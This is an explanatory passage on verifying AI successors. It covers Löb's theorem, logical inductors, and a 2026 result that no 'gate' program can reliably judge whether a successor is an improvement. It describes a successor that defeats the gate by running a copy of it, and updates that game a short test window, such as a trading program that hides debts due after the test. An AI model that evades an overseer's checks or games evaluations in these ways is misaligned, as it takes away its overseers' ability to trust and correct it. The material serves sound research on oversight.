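Another approach is to change the logic. Löb's theorem assumes that an agent believes everything its logic proves, believes whatever follows from its beliefs, and, when it believes something, believes that it believes it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about themselves, and it proposes two replacements. Any replacement that keeps self-referential sentences has to weaken at least one of these three assumptions or the agent's trust in its own beliefs. Weakening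 the first two may be acceptable for a limited agent, since they amount to logical omniscience, but the agent can then draw fewer conclusions about its successor.

An agent can also rely on probabilities instead of certainty. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors trust their own later probabilities. Roughly, a logical inductor's current probability for a statement, conditional on its later probability being above 90%, is at least about 90%. This avoids Löb's theorem because the inductor never has to be certain that its later beliefs are true. But the guarantee covers only beliefs, not actions, and holds only in the limit.

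*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* also questions how relevant the obstacle is in practice, since AI's successes have come from statistical learning rather than logic-based systems. Developers usually test a new version of a learning system before it replaces the old one.

### Testing a successor

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study a program they call a gate. It receives the current agent and a proposed successor, and must always stop after either accepting or rejecting the successor. They prove that no gate accepts all the better successors and rejects all the others.

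Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 and 0 otherwise, and the current agent scores 0. A successor can contain a copy of the gate and run it on itself. It outputs 0 if the gate accepts it, which makes it no better than the current agent, and 1 if the gate rejects it, which makes it an improvement. The gate is wrong either way, so no gate can judge every successor correctly. The offer that pays only if the agent refuses it works the same way. Even a gate that can toss coins and is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time is impossible. No search program can both always find an improvement when a list of proposals contains one and never return a proposal that isn't an improvement.

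The theorem sets a stricter standard than a cautious overseer needs. If its proof system is sound, a gate that accepts only successors proven to be better will never accept a worse one, though it will miss some improvements. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result about gates is close to Rice's 1953 theorem, which implies that no program can always determine what other programs compute.

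An exact gate is possible if the score depends only on a successor's first T steps. The gate runs each candidate for T steps and compares the results. A candidate can't defeat this gate by running a copy of it, because the gate takes more than T steps to run. The overseer therefore needs enough computation to run the gate, but doesn't need to match everything the successor will do later.

But an update can raise the score on a short test while lowering the true score, and Moser and colleagues construct a series of successors in which every update does so. For example, each new version of a trading program might earn slightly more during a one-month test by taking on larger debts that come due in the second month. Every version would pass a gate that covers only the first month.
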